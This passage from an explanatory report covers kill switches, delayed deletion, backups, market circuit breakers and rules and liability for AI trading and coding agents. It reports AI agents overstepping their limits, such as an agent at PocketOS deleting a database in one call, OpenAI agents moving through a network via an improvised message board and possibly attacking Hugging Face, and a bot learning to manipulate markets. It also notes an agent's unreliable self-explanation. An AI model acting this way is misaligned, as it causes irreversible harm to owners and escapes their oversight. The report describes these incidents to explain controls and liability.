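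Article 14 fills some of these gaps by requiring firms to have arrangements for shutting down an algorithm and managing its remaining orders and positions without disrupting the market. The regulation doesn't specify whether to sell, hold or offset a position, which is sensible because the safest choice depends on what the firm holds and who is willing to buy it.

Trading venues need their own kill switch. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires them to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders when the member asks and is technically unable to do it, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, and after the venue or a regulator has suspended trading access. This helps when a firm's own systems have failed, but it too covers only orders that have not traded.

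Article 12 applies to investment firms and does not cover coding agents. A private investor running a trading bot has to rely on whatever controls the broker or exchange provides.

### How to carry out a stop

The trigger for a stop should be specific enough for software to detect, such as a daily loss of $1,000 or more than 20 deleted records in a minute. An alert alone may not lead anyone to stop the agent. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents using an improvised message board to move through its network. The staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). For the most serious triggers, it is safer for software to stop the agent first and a person to decide afterwards whether it can continue.

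A person responsible for deciding when to stop an agent needs clear authority to do so without asking the trader or developer who owns it. The European rules require compliance staff to have access to the kill switch, or to be in contact at all times with someone who does. Firms must also test whether the right people can reach each other outside trading hours. The person on duty will sometimes stop a healthy system by mistake, and if the firm punishes every false alarm, staff will learn to wait before using the kill switch.

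The next step is to revoke the agent's access from somewhere the agent can't reach. ICAEW's *Setting up an AI agent correctly part 2* (2026), guidance from a British accountancy body, recommends a switch that cuts off access to databases and other services and works outside the AI's reasoning, so that the AI can't override it. To revoke access quickly, the owner needs a list of the agent's credentials, and also has to check whether the agent created or found others.

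The owner of a trading bot should revoke its access before cancelling its orders, or the bot may replace each order as soon as it is cancelled. The kill switch needs its own key, because revoking a key it shared with the bot would also prevent the owner from cancelling orders. An order can also execute before the cancellation arrives, so the owner must check the broker's records to find out what the bot holds.

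The owner can then put the system into a safe state. For a shop's database, this might mean letting customers view their orders but not place new ones until someone has repaired the records. For a trading account, it might mean holding two offsetting positions until the owner can close both together.

Before a restart, the owner should find the cause, issue new credentials and compare the system's records with those of the broker or cloud provider. Restarting with lower limits is also wise, since the diagnosis may be wrong. OpenAI, for example, decides separately for each type of work whether to bring a model back, and when it does, it restricts network access and monitors the work.

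Nobody can rely on these safeguards without testing them. European firms must test their shutdown arrangements every year. They must also test whether their systems and controls can cope with twice the highest number of messages they handled in the previous six months. A developer can run a similar test by stopping an agent halfway through a change to a copy of the database, then trying to restore the service.

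### When a switch is too late

If a fault causes losses at a steady rate, the loss before a stop is roughly:

loss = rate of loss × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

Suppose a bot loses $50 a second by constantly buying and selling, and an alert appears after five seconds. If the owner presses the kill switch two minutes after the alert, she loses $6,250. If software stops the bot as soon as the alert appears, she loses $250.

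The European rules require firms' alerts to appear within five seconds of the event, which may still be too slow to prevent a large loss at a big firm. Knight lost an average of about $170,000 a second over 45 minutes. At that rate, a five-second alert followed by a one-minute decision would have limited the loss to about $11 million, far less than Knight actually lost but still more than many firms could afford.

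A kill switch cannot stop an irreversible action that takes only one call. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database with a single request, so the deletion was complete before anyone could have received an alert. A kill switch is also too late once an agent has published a password. A gate has to block such actions before they happen, or the system has to be built to make them reversible.

Slow damage can also go unnoticed, so nobody uses the kill switch. An agent that corrupts ten customer records a day will corrupt about 900 in three months. When OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents might have attacked Hugging Face, the main break-in had already been over for a week.

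### Delayed deletion

Delayed deletion gives the owner time to reverse a mistake. In Railway's version, which Abdelwahab describes, the software marks a storage volume for deletion and schedules the deletion for later. The owner can cancel any time before then.

Railway's API lacked the website's 48-hour delay, and this had already affected another customer, whose volume was deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent, as the API's documentation warned. Railway therefore knew about the missing delay but had not treated it as a fault.

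After the PocketOS incident, Railway added the delay to its API and began delaying the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through Railway's MCP server, where the user chooses which projects the agent can reach and the agent gets a short-lived token that is not stored on the computer. He claims that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project.

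A 48-hour delay can also run out before anyone notices the deletion. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive at 6 p.m. on Friday, the deletion becomes permanent at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before staff return to work. A week would be safer for data that nobody checks every day, though the owner would pay for the extra storage. The agent's credential must not allow it to shorten the delay or empty the bin, or the agent could undo the protection with a second request.

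Delayed deletion doesn't help when an agent overwrites data without deleting the file or database, so the owner needs earlier copies to restore it. Overwriting was slightly more common than deletion in the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected.

### Separate backups

How much data an owner can recover depends on how often backups are made and how long they are kept. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly backups for 27 days and monthly backups for 89 days, according to its *Backups*. Suppose an agent corrupts a shop's price list on 1 June and nobody notices until 10 June. All the surviving daily backups contain the wrong prices, so the owner needs a weekly or monthly backup from before the mistake.

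Point-in-time recovery reduces the amount of good data lost. The database continuously records its changes, so the owner can rebuild it as it was at a chosen moment. If an agent deletes a table at 2.03 p.m., the owner can restore the database to its state at 2.02, whereas restoring the previous midnight's backup would lose all the morning's orders.

Restoring a backup on Railway also removes any newer backups, so an owner who restores last month's copy may lose last week's, which might have been the better choice. Railway does keep the current volume and attaches the old data as a new one, so the owner can review the change before applying it. It is still safer to save a separate copy of everything before restoring anything.

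Railway's volume backups also work only within the same project and environment. To move the data elsewhere, the owner needs an export, a file that another database can load. A copy with another provider is useful if an agent makes a mistake or the original provider fails. On 19 May 2026, Railway had a major interruption, which its incident report links to its Google Cloud account.

The backup should have different credentials from the live system, and the agent should not have them or be able to request them. ICAEW goes further and recommends keeping backups on disconnected drives. An agent can't delete files on an unplugged drive, but the copy is only as recent as the last time someone plugged it in. Owners should also practise restoring their backups, since an untested copy may be incomplete.

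### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

Traders can't restore a backup of the market, so exchanges try to interrupt a sudden fall before too many bad trades have taken place.

The best-known example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell and recovered within minutes. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the CFTC and SEC, the agencies that regulate American futures and securities. The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract based on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a later date for a price agreed now.

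At 2.32 that afternoon, with traders already nervous about Greek debt, an investment fund started selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them to one another. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster, even though few buyers intended to keep the contracts. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the fund had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number.

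Between 2.41 and 2.45, the E-Mini fell by more than 5 per cent. At 28 seconds past 2.45, an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in it for five seconds. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but could not trade (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause allowed buyers to return and led to the recovery. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and nobody can know what would have happened without the pause. But the selling algorithm's activity offers some support. The algorithm had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2.45 and kept selling until about 2.51, while prices were rising, so the seller leaving the market can't explain the recovery. The pause had given buyers time to respond without stopping the algorithm.

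Other automatic stops made the crash worse. Many firms that normally offered to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move, so that staff could check the data and the firm's risks. Pausing made sense for each firm, but so many paused or withdrew that some shares had almost no buyers left, and a few traded for a penny. The prices of individual shares kept collapsing after the E-Mini had started to recover.

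The exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their level at 2.40. This helped investors who had sold shares for a penny, but not those who had sold at half price. During the crash, firms had also worried that their trades might be cancelled. A firm that buys shares and sells a matching future is protected from price moves, but if an exchange cancels the share purchase, the firm is left with the future alone.

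### Circuit breakers today

A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading in a security or a whole market when prices move too far or too fast. In June 2010, the SEC approved a five-minute pause for any covered share whose price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). A system called limit up–limit down later replaced this rule. It sets a band around a share's recent price and blocks trades outside it. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading normally pauses, and the exchange first tries to reopen it after five minutes, according to CertFuel, a site for people taking American brokerage exams.

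The price band prevents trades at absurd prices, which is better than cancelling them afterwards. It doesn't help an investor who sells too cheaply within the band.

American exchanges also have circuit breakers for the whole stock market. The versions in force in 2010 needed a fall of at least 10 per cent and did not trigger during the flash crash. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* describes the lower thresholds that replaced them, which are falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close. A fall of 7 or 13 per cent before 3.25 pm stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. On 6 May 2010 the main indices were down more than 4 per cent before they fell another 5 to 6 per cent, so the present rule would probably have stopped trading that afternoon.

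These halts are rare. The brokerage Moomoo's guide *What is Circuit Breakers?* lists one in 1997 and four in March 2020. Futures exchanges have their own price limits, which vary between contracts. The law firm Sidley's summary *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) notes that some limits pause trading briefly, while others can end it for the day.

A trading pause could help when AI agents all sell on the same false report, because it gives their owners time to check the report. But if the agents reread it and reach the same decision, they will send the same orders when the market reopens.

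### Stopping AI agents across a whole market

In June 2026, Breeden suggested that the Bank of England's work with the BIS and the Bundesbank could explore whether markets need new controls, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market in a crash caused by faulty AI models. The Bank is also using the AI Consortium, a group of experts from finance, technology and academia that it runs with the FCA, to explore how to govern autonomous agents.

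An ordinary circuit breaker is easier to build than one that stops only faulty AI models, because it reacts to prices, whatever caused the fall. To stop only the faulty models, an exchange would have to find their orders among everyone else's. European firms must already know which algorithm sent each order, but an exchange can't tell from this whether 50 firms' algorithms all depend on the same language model. Halting everyone avoids this problem, but it also keeps out the buyers who might have ended the crash.

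Shutting down a faulty AI model could also interrupt payments. For example, if a bank uses the same model to trade and to check outgoing payments for fraud, switching it off could delay people's wages. The bank could avoid this by giving each function a separate switch and keeping a simpler system ready to process payments.

Discussing cyber attacks, Breeden raises the possibility that one institution could take over another's basic functions during a disruption. She cites Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, launched in 2022, as a model. Such arrangements would make a stop less dangerous, but a bank would need to set them up before an emergency.

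Denton, in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, suggests that withdrawing an agent's access to payment services such as Visa or Stripe could also act as a kill switch, because an agent that cannot pay for anything cannot do much on a large scale. Denton works in the Bank's payments operations division but was writing on its staff blog, so this is not Bank policy. He also suggests registering the wallets that agents control, capping the value of their payments and preparing powers to block them in high-risk situations. All of these measures could be relaxed later if the danger proved smaller than expected.

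An agent could get around such a block by using cryptocurrency. Denton replies that the agent would usually still need an exchange or another regulated service to convert the money, and authorities could block it there. An agent that uses its owner's ordinary card is a harder problem, because the network may not be able to tell the agent's purchases from the owner's. The block also would not prevent harm that requires no payment, such as deleting a database with a key the agent already has.

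## Testing, supervision and records for software that trades

Order limits and kill switches apply to an algorithm that is already trading. Regulators also give trading firms duties that start when somebody first proposes to let an algorithm trade.

In the European Union, these duties come from Article 17 of MiFID II, the main EU law on investment firms and trading venues, and from Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which sets out the details. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) explains how ESMA wants national regulators to apply the rules. It is not binding, but ESMA encourages them to use it in inspections.

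The rules cover any trading in which a computer algorithm decides some part of an order, such as its timing, price or size. A trading agent that decides to sell 300 shares is covered even if a trader must approve the order, because the algorithm set the quantity. A program that only points out a trading opportunity is not covered, as long as no algorithm then decides any part of the order.

### Before an algorithm goes live

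Before a firm uses a trading agent for European shares, it has to check that its software communicates correctly with the exchange's. This is called conformance testing. For example, the exchange might reject a price with too many decimal places, and the firm needs to know what its software does next. The firm also has to test whether the agent behaves as intended and whether it would make a disorderly market worse. Most firms do this in a simulated market.

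A person chosen by senior management must then authorise the launch. The agent must start under preset limits, including caps on how many securities it trades and how many venues it sends orders to.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how ten firms that trade with their own money carry out these duties in Britain. The firms launched algorithms slowly and in stages, and some began with small pilot trades that staff checked closely. Many repeated the full review when they moved a long-established algorithm to a new market. A staged launch with close checks might have exposed Knight Capital's faulty server before it did much damage.

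Testing was less consistent. Some firms' simulations covered too few market conditions. Others tested mainly whether an algorithm worked and relied on checks after the trades to catch market manipulation. This is risky with an agent that learns from rewards, because it might learn to manipulate the market, like the bot in FMSB's example.

Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the suppliers' simulations, and some had a poor understanding of how those algorithms were developed. The problem is worse for a firm that rents a language model, because the supplier has tested the model for general use and not for that firm's trading.

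The review covers only ten firms of one type, and it mostly reports what "some" or "many" of them did, without giving numbers. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, adds that the regulator asked two of the firms for attestations, or formal confirmations, that they would make the necessary improvements.

### Monitoring, annual review and named responsibility

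The trader in charge of an algorithm and a separate risk team must both monitor its trading in real time, so both need to know what it is supposed to do. The better firms in the FCA's review kept an inventory that described each algorithm's intended behaviour and named its owner, approved operators and markets. Some inventories left out the approved operators, so someone investigating a strange order could not tell whether the person running the algorithm had permission.

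European firms must also assess their algorithms and controls every year. ESMA expects them to state whether they comply with each article of the regulation. The risk team leads the assessment and senior management approves it. ESMA wants regulators to check that the assessment takes account of AI. Some of the firms that the FCA reviewed had left out IT outsourcing, the part that would cover a rented language model.

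In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with market access to review their controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify annually that the controls comply with the rule. This makes one named person answerable for the controls, but the certificate doesn't cover each algorithm, so a firm can introduce a new trading agent without a new certification.

FINRA also requires each broker to have a supervisory system suited to its business. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its oversight report for 2026, confirms that this duty applies to AI. It suggests that firms consider how to track an agent's actions, how to restrict what it can do and where a person should review its work. A broker could reasonably choose other controls.

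ESMA says a firm that uses a third party's algorithm remains fully and solely responsible for complying with the rules. The firm must be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithm works, and the firm must be able to explain how AI affects its decisions. The law firm CMS points out in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that many AI tools may not be explainable in this way.

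### When the supplier updates the model

Suppose the firm's trading agent passes its tests in March. The firm's own code stays the same, but in April the supplier replaces the language model with a newer version under the same name, and a trader adds "act quickly on bad news" to the prompt.

According to the law firm Macfarlanes, firms must test an algorithm before launch and again after any material change. ESMA defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Its examples do not mention prompts or language models, but several describe similar changes.

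| Change to the agent | ESMA's closest example | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier updates the model | Retraining or modifying a machine learning component | How the firm finds out about an unannounced update |
| Trader edits the prompt | Altering how the algorithm decides price, timing or quantity | Whether a trivial edit counts |
| Firm moves to another model supplier | Replacing a third-party provider | Whether tests of the old model still have any value |
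| Agent adds to its memory of past trades | Small changes that build up over time | When the firm has to test again |

Both of the April changes could alter the agent's behaviour, so the firm should treat them as material. It would then have to record when each change was made and have someone approve it. ESMA does not say whether the result is a new algorithm or a new version of the old one. That distinction affects the firm's inventory, but the agent needs the same testing either way.

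Prompts are worth including. In *TradeTrap*, reversed cues in an agent's instructions made it trade far more often, and Wang and Saxena found that changing one name in a news report could make a model much more likely to sell.

Almost any edit "may" alter behaviour, even a corrected spelling mistake. Requiring a full review of every edit will tempt traders to make changes without reporting them, but traders allowed to classify their own edits will sometimes wrongly call them minor. Some firms in the FCA's review had a senior manager approve every change, and some looked for material changes that staff had misclassified. For prompts, it would take less work to run every edit through a fixed set of market situations and order a full review if the agent's decisions change.

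A firm can't review an update it doesn't know about. Its contract should let it choose a fixed model version and require notice before that version changes. Suppliers eventually withdraw old models, though, so a fixed version only gives the firm time to test the replacement. ESMA also wants firms to have access to their suppliers' test records, but a small trading firm will have little power to demand these from a company like OpenAI or Google.

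Memory is the hardest case because it can change an agent's behaviour without anyone making an edit that a manager could approve. An agent that stores the result of each trade may behave differently in June than in March, even with the same model and prompt. ESMA warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change, but it sets no threshold. The firm could clear the memory or repeat its tests on a schedule.

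### Why one successful test proves little

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and usually picks from the likely ones partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a sale on one run and no trade on the next. Always choosing the most likely word reduces this variation, but small differences in how the supplier's computers process a request can still change the result when two words are almost equally likely.

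A fixed-rule bot that handles a situation correctly once will normally do so again if nothing else changes, but a trading agent might not. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake 1 per cent of the time when it reads a certain kind of news. It would have a 99 per cent chance of passing one test and about a 37 per cent chance of passing 100 independent tests (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If it then reads 20 such news items a day, it will make a serious mistake about once a week.

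If a firm runs n independent tests without a failure, it can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below roughly 3 ÷ n. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. TradingAgents took about four minutes per decision, so at that speed 3,000 runs would take about 200 hours of computing for one market situation. Running many tests at once shortens the wait, but the firm has to start again with each new model version.

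Delegated Regulation 2017/589 does not set a number of test runs or an acceptable failure rate, so two firms could both claim to have tested their agents even if one ran each situation once and the other ran it 3,000 times. The firm also has to avoid testing with past events that may be in the model's training data.

### Reconstructing an order

If a regulator asks why a rule-based bot sold 300 shares one morning, the firm can rerun the same code on that morning's prices and reproduce the order. A trading agent given the same prices might hold the shares instead, and the rerun would then not explain the sale. The law firm A&O Shearman notes the same difficulty in its summary of the Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA's board commissioned and published in July 2026.

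The firm therefore has to save the evidence when the agent makes its decision. FINRA suggests keeping logs of prompts and outputs and recording which model version the firm used and when. A full reconstruction also needs:

- the prices, news and tool results that the agent received
- the model's settings and the contents of its memory
- the results of any automatic checks and the name of anyone who approved the order
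- the broker's order number, which connects all this to the trade

European law requires high-frequency trading firms to keep time-ordered records of all their orders, including cancelled ones. Those records need not include the text that led a language model to place an order. Prompt logs, which record that text, need protection because they may contain clients' private information. The agent must not be able to edit them.

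Even with complete logs, investigators can't tell why the model chose to sell. The agent's own explanation can be poor evidence, as the PocketOS "confession" shows. Investigators can learn more by running the saved prompt many times with and without a suspicious item. If the agent sells in 90 of 100 runs with a particular news story and in 5 of 100 without it, the story probably caused the sale. This test works only while the old model is available, which is another reason for firms to negotiate over when a supplier may withdraw it.

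### When a customer connects her own agent

Suppose a customer connects a general AI model to a brokerage account holding $5,000 and tells it to buy good technology companies. The agent puts all the money into one company, whose shares then fall 40 per cent. The customer loses $2,000, even though every program worked and the order was within the account's limits.

At American brokers that let customers connect AI agents, a customer would bear the loss from an agent's mistake under the terms they accepted. Robinhood says it doesn't control, supervise or audit these agents, according to Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake*. Its support staff can compare the customer's instruction with what the agent did, which could help show what went wrong but doesn't commit Robinhood to repaying the loss. Even Coinbase Advisor, a separate product registered with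 the SEC as an investment adviser, leaves customers responsible for their own trading.

The broker's order checks don't test whether a purchase suits the customer. *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), by the American law firm Debevoise, says existing duties apply in full when a broker or adviser uses AI to recommend investments. In this example, the customer chose the model that made the recommendation, and the model's supplier may not be a broker or a registered adviser.

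Finder reports that eight Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee raised this gap with the SEC in June 2026, concerned that the companies building such agents work largely outside securities regulation. Their letter asked 13 questions and requested answers by 31 July.

Other American firms avoid the problem by keeping outside agents away from trades and payments. *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk* (Pan, 2026) reports that Schwab blocks unauthorised agents that log in with a customer's password. Schwab plans to offer a controlled connection through which an outside model could read balances and research but not move money. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that customers who give outside agents access to their accounts should understand that there is a "liability transfer". A court might not always agree with the bank's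 view of who should pay.

In the EU, the broker may have more responsibility for the customer's agent. Some brokers offer direct electronic access, which lets clients send orders to an exchange through the broker's membership. If such a client is not an investment firm, ESMA holds the broker solely responsible for ensuring that the client's algorithmic trading complies with the rules. But an ordinary retail account usually doesn't provide this access.

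In its briefing, ESMA also treats a firm as engaging in algorithmic trading if it executes an order generated by another market participant's algorithm. Taken literally, this would make a broker the algorithmic trader for every customer's agent, and the broker might have to test models it did not choose. CMS finds it unclear how this would work, or whether ESMA meant only cases where firms outsource their trading. In any case, a duty to check orders does not oblige the broker to refund a bad investment.

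In Sweden, savers' protection depends on who provides the algorithm. Realtid's *Småspararna lämnar över kontrollen av aktieportföljen till AI* describes Avanza Sigma, a service in which a licensed firm's algorithm chooses shares for customers with at least one million kronor to invest. The firm must handle complaints and assess whether the service suits each customer. Savers who build their own agents have neither protection, and Sweden's financial regulator doesn't supervise those agents.

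The EU's AI Act does little to fill the gap because it does not class AI trading as high-risk, so its strictest duties do not apply to trading systems. ESMA notes that the list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year.

### India's rules for retail algorithms

India regulates retail algorithmic trading directly. Its securities regulator, SEBI, issued *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* in February 2025. The earlier framework, from 2012, was designed mainly for institutions, according to *What SEBI's New Algo Trading Rules Mean For You*, a broker's guide by George.

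The new rules treat the broker as the principal and a company that supplies algorithms through it as the broker's agent. This gives customers a regulated firm to complain to. The broker Sahi explains that algorithmic orders also carry an identifier from the exchange, so investigators can trace them. Sahi summarises the rules as requiring every algorithm to be registered, but investors who write their own have to register them, through their broker, only if they send orders faster than a set threshold, which the exchanges put at ten a second.

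Requiring registration at ten orders a second makes sense for catching fast bots that could flood an exchange, but it misses most trading agents, because a language model that takes minutes to decide will never trade that fast. A customer's homemade agent could lose all her money, or join thousands of others in selling on a false report, without reaching the threshold.

India's rules on updates are clearer than ESMA's in one respect. A company that sells a "black box" algorithm, whose logic customers can't see, must register it again when that logic changes. It is less clear whether a supplier's update to the underlying language model counts as a change in logic when the company's own code and prompt stay the same.

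SEBI delayed the start of the rules twice. It first moved the date from 1 August 2025 to 1 October after requests from brokers and algorithm vendors (SEBI, 2025). It then set a series of milestones. From 5 January 2026, brokers that missed them could not take on new retail customers for algorithmic trading through an API, and the full rules became compulsory for all brokers on 1 April. The National Stock Exchange's website now has an application procedure for brokers that want to let retail customers connect their own algorithms (NSE).

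### Are technology-neutral rules enough?

American and European regulators have mostly applied their existing rules to AI. FINRA describes its rules as technologically neutral, meaning they apply regardless of the tools a firm uses. Its chief information officer, Steve Randich, said firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI", according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*.

There is a strong case for applying the same rules whether or not AI is involved. A $444 billion order is dangerous whether a person or a language model created it, and a rule that covers both avoids arguments about what counts as AI. Knight Capital failed without any AI, because of poor testing, unclear alerts and weak limits. Separate AI rules could also go out of date before they took effect.

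Some existing duties depend on assumptions that trading agents weaken. Testing is most useful when an algorithm behaves the same way after the test, and supervision works best when staff can predict what the algorithm will do. Greg Ruppert, a senior FINRA executive, writes in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that AI agents may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision assumes, but his article creates no new requirements.

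Two British regulators expressed stronger doubts in June 2026. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told a technology conference on 24 June that in some areas "traditional rule-making simply won't work anymore". In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, Rathi (2026) argued that legislation would never keep up with the technology. His main example was buy now, pay later credit, which took about six years to come under FCA regulation, though the FCA intervened sooner. He wanted the regulator to work more closely with firms and act before the law changed, while keeping accountability clear.

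Six days later, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England said that existing frameworks were not built for autonomous agents and that it was probably unrealistic to rely on a person to oversee every action. Seers, reporting for Reuters, described this as a potential shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing frameworks were sufficient.

Rathi objected mainly that rules take too long to write, which is as much an argument against detailed AI rules as for them, whereas Breeden objected that neutral rules may leave gaps. In *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, a law firm's commentary on both speeches, Berchem concludes that traditional rules are "somewhat obsolete". That goes further than Rathi, who said some areas would still need detailed rules.

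The FCA has since kept to its existing powers. Rathi told Parliament's Treasury Committee on 13 October that the regulator was not yet asking for new ones, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). He accepted that regulation might eventually have to extend to AI tools that give general financial information, but said this was partly a question for Parliament. On 19 October, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that they create no new regulatory expectations.

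In October, the FCA said that firms' incident reporting must cover significant AI failures and near misses (The Paypers, *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*, 2026). If an order limit blocks an agent's attempt to sell a hundred times too many shares, nobody loses money and outsiders would normally never hear of it. Reports of such cases could show regulators how often agents fail and whether several firms' agents are making the same mistake.

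A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, published on 26 October, found that 80 per cent of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents. According to Legal 500, most of these agents support decisions that people make and carry out. The figures describe only the firms that took part.

On 24 November, the FCA published its expectations for AI agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Firms and their senior managers remain responsible for the AI they use, whether they built or bought it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* reports that firms must show they understand how much autonomy their systems have and how to control them under stress. The FCA can fine firms that break existing rules and ban individuals from regulated work.

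The same guidance starts to address customers' own agents. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that firms should work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has agreed to and what the agent may do. A technology company may need authorisation if its agent carries out regulated activities, however it describes itself.

For professional firms, existing duties cover most of what can go wrong, and regulators could cover much of the rest by saying how many test runs they expect and which prompt changes need approval. Retail agents are harder to cover because neutral rules mostly place duties on regulated firms, while a retail customer chooses the model and an unregulated company may supply it. Herding is a problem for both kinds of agent, since a firm can test its own agent thoroughly without knowing how many others will sell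 on the same news. The FCA plans to hold a policy sprint on agents with firms and technology providers, and is working on a framework that would cover an agent's identity and the authority its owner has given it.

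## Rules and liability for coding agents

A European trading firm has to test an algorithm before launch, choose a person to authorise it and keep a kill switch ready. No comparable law covers a company that lets a coding agent change its live systems. Some industries, such as banking, have computer security rules, but these apply to software in general. Most companies can give an agent full access to a customer database without telling any regulator.

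Coding agents fall under general laws, official advice, voluntary standards, product defaults and contracts. These differ mainly in what happens to someone who ignores them.

| Kind of rule | Who has to follow it | What happens to those who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Everyone it covers | A regulator can fine them, or a court can order them to pay compensation |
| Official guidance | Nobody | Usually nothing, though a court may use it to judge what a careful company would do |
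| Voluntary standard | Companies that have promised a customer to follow it | The customer can claim for breach of contract |
| Product default | Users who leave the setting alone | Nothing, because users can change it unless an administrator has locked it |
| Contract terms | The parties to the contract | The other side can claim, up to any limit in the contract |

### The AI Act, data protection and cyber security

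The EU's AI Act regulates AI mainly according to its use. Apart from its bans, its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Writing and deploying software is not on the high-risk list, so these requirements normally don't apply to a general coding agent. For example, a program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but using Claude Code to build it does not make Claude Code high-risk.

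Most of the high-risk duties have not started. An amendment that took effect in July moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Companies that make general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including giving technical information to businesses that build on their models. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. None of these rules requires a check on each command an agent runs or gives anyone a right to compensation for a deleted database.

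The EU AI Act's maximum fine of €35 million or 7 per cent of global turnover applies to practices the Act bans outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring. ICAEW cites this maximum when warning companies about agents that go rogue, but accidentally deleting data is not a banned practice.

Data protection law is a more immediate concern for a company that uses coding agents. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the accidental loss of customers' personal data can be a breach even if nobody stole it. The company responsible for the data normally has to notify its regulator within 72 hours, unless the loss is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The company also needs suitable security, including the ability to restore data after an incident. Poor security can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, and it is no defence that an AI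 agent deleted the data.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software sold in the EU that connects to a device or a network, so it probably covers coding agents that developers install on their computers. From 11 December 2027, makers must supply products with secure default settings and fix security flaws during a stated support period. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. If attackers had used the Docker Sandboxes flaw to steal developers' keys, Docker would probably have had to send that warning.

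The Act is better suited to leaked keys and prompt injection than to an agent that exceeds its instructions. An agent that deletes a database with a valid token may not have exploited any flaw that the agent's maker would have to report.

### Claiming for lost photographs

The European Union's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products and counts software as a product. IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, says the directive covers AI systems and software supplied as an online service. The directive exempts free, open-source software developed outside a commercial activity.

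The directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A correction published in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December. Courts may have to decide whether an agent first sold in 2025 and updated every week since counts as a new product.

Suppose Ana buys a coding agent after that date, asks it to tidy up a hobby project, and it deletes her family photographs. She has to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, given its instructions, its foreseeable uses and any ability to keep learning after sale. If a product is meant to prevent damage, as a sandbox is, the court also considers whether it failed to do so.

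Ana is unlikely to know why the agent deleted the photographs. If she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs. If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes that the agent was defective. The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, Ana may only need to show that a defect was likely. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

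The maker has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence would be hard to use for accidental deletions, which users have reported many times. The maker also can't escape liability by showing that a later update under its control introduced the defect. This matters for coding agents because a supplier can change the model after the sale.

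If the agent was defective because of a model supplied by another company, that company may be liable too, and Ana can claim the full amount from either. The maker owes her the same amount even if an attacker contributed to the damage, for example through prompt injection. It may owe her less if she was partly at fault, perhaps because she had turned off the agent's safety checks. The maker cannot use its terms of service to exclude or limit its liability to her.

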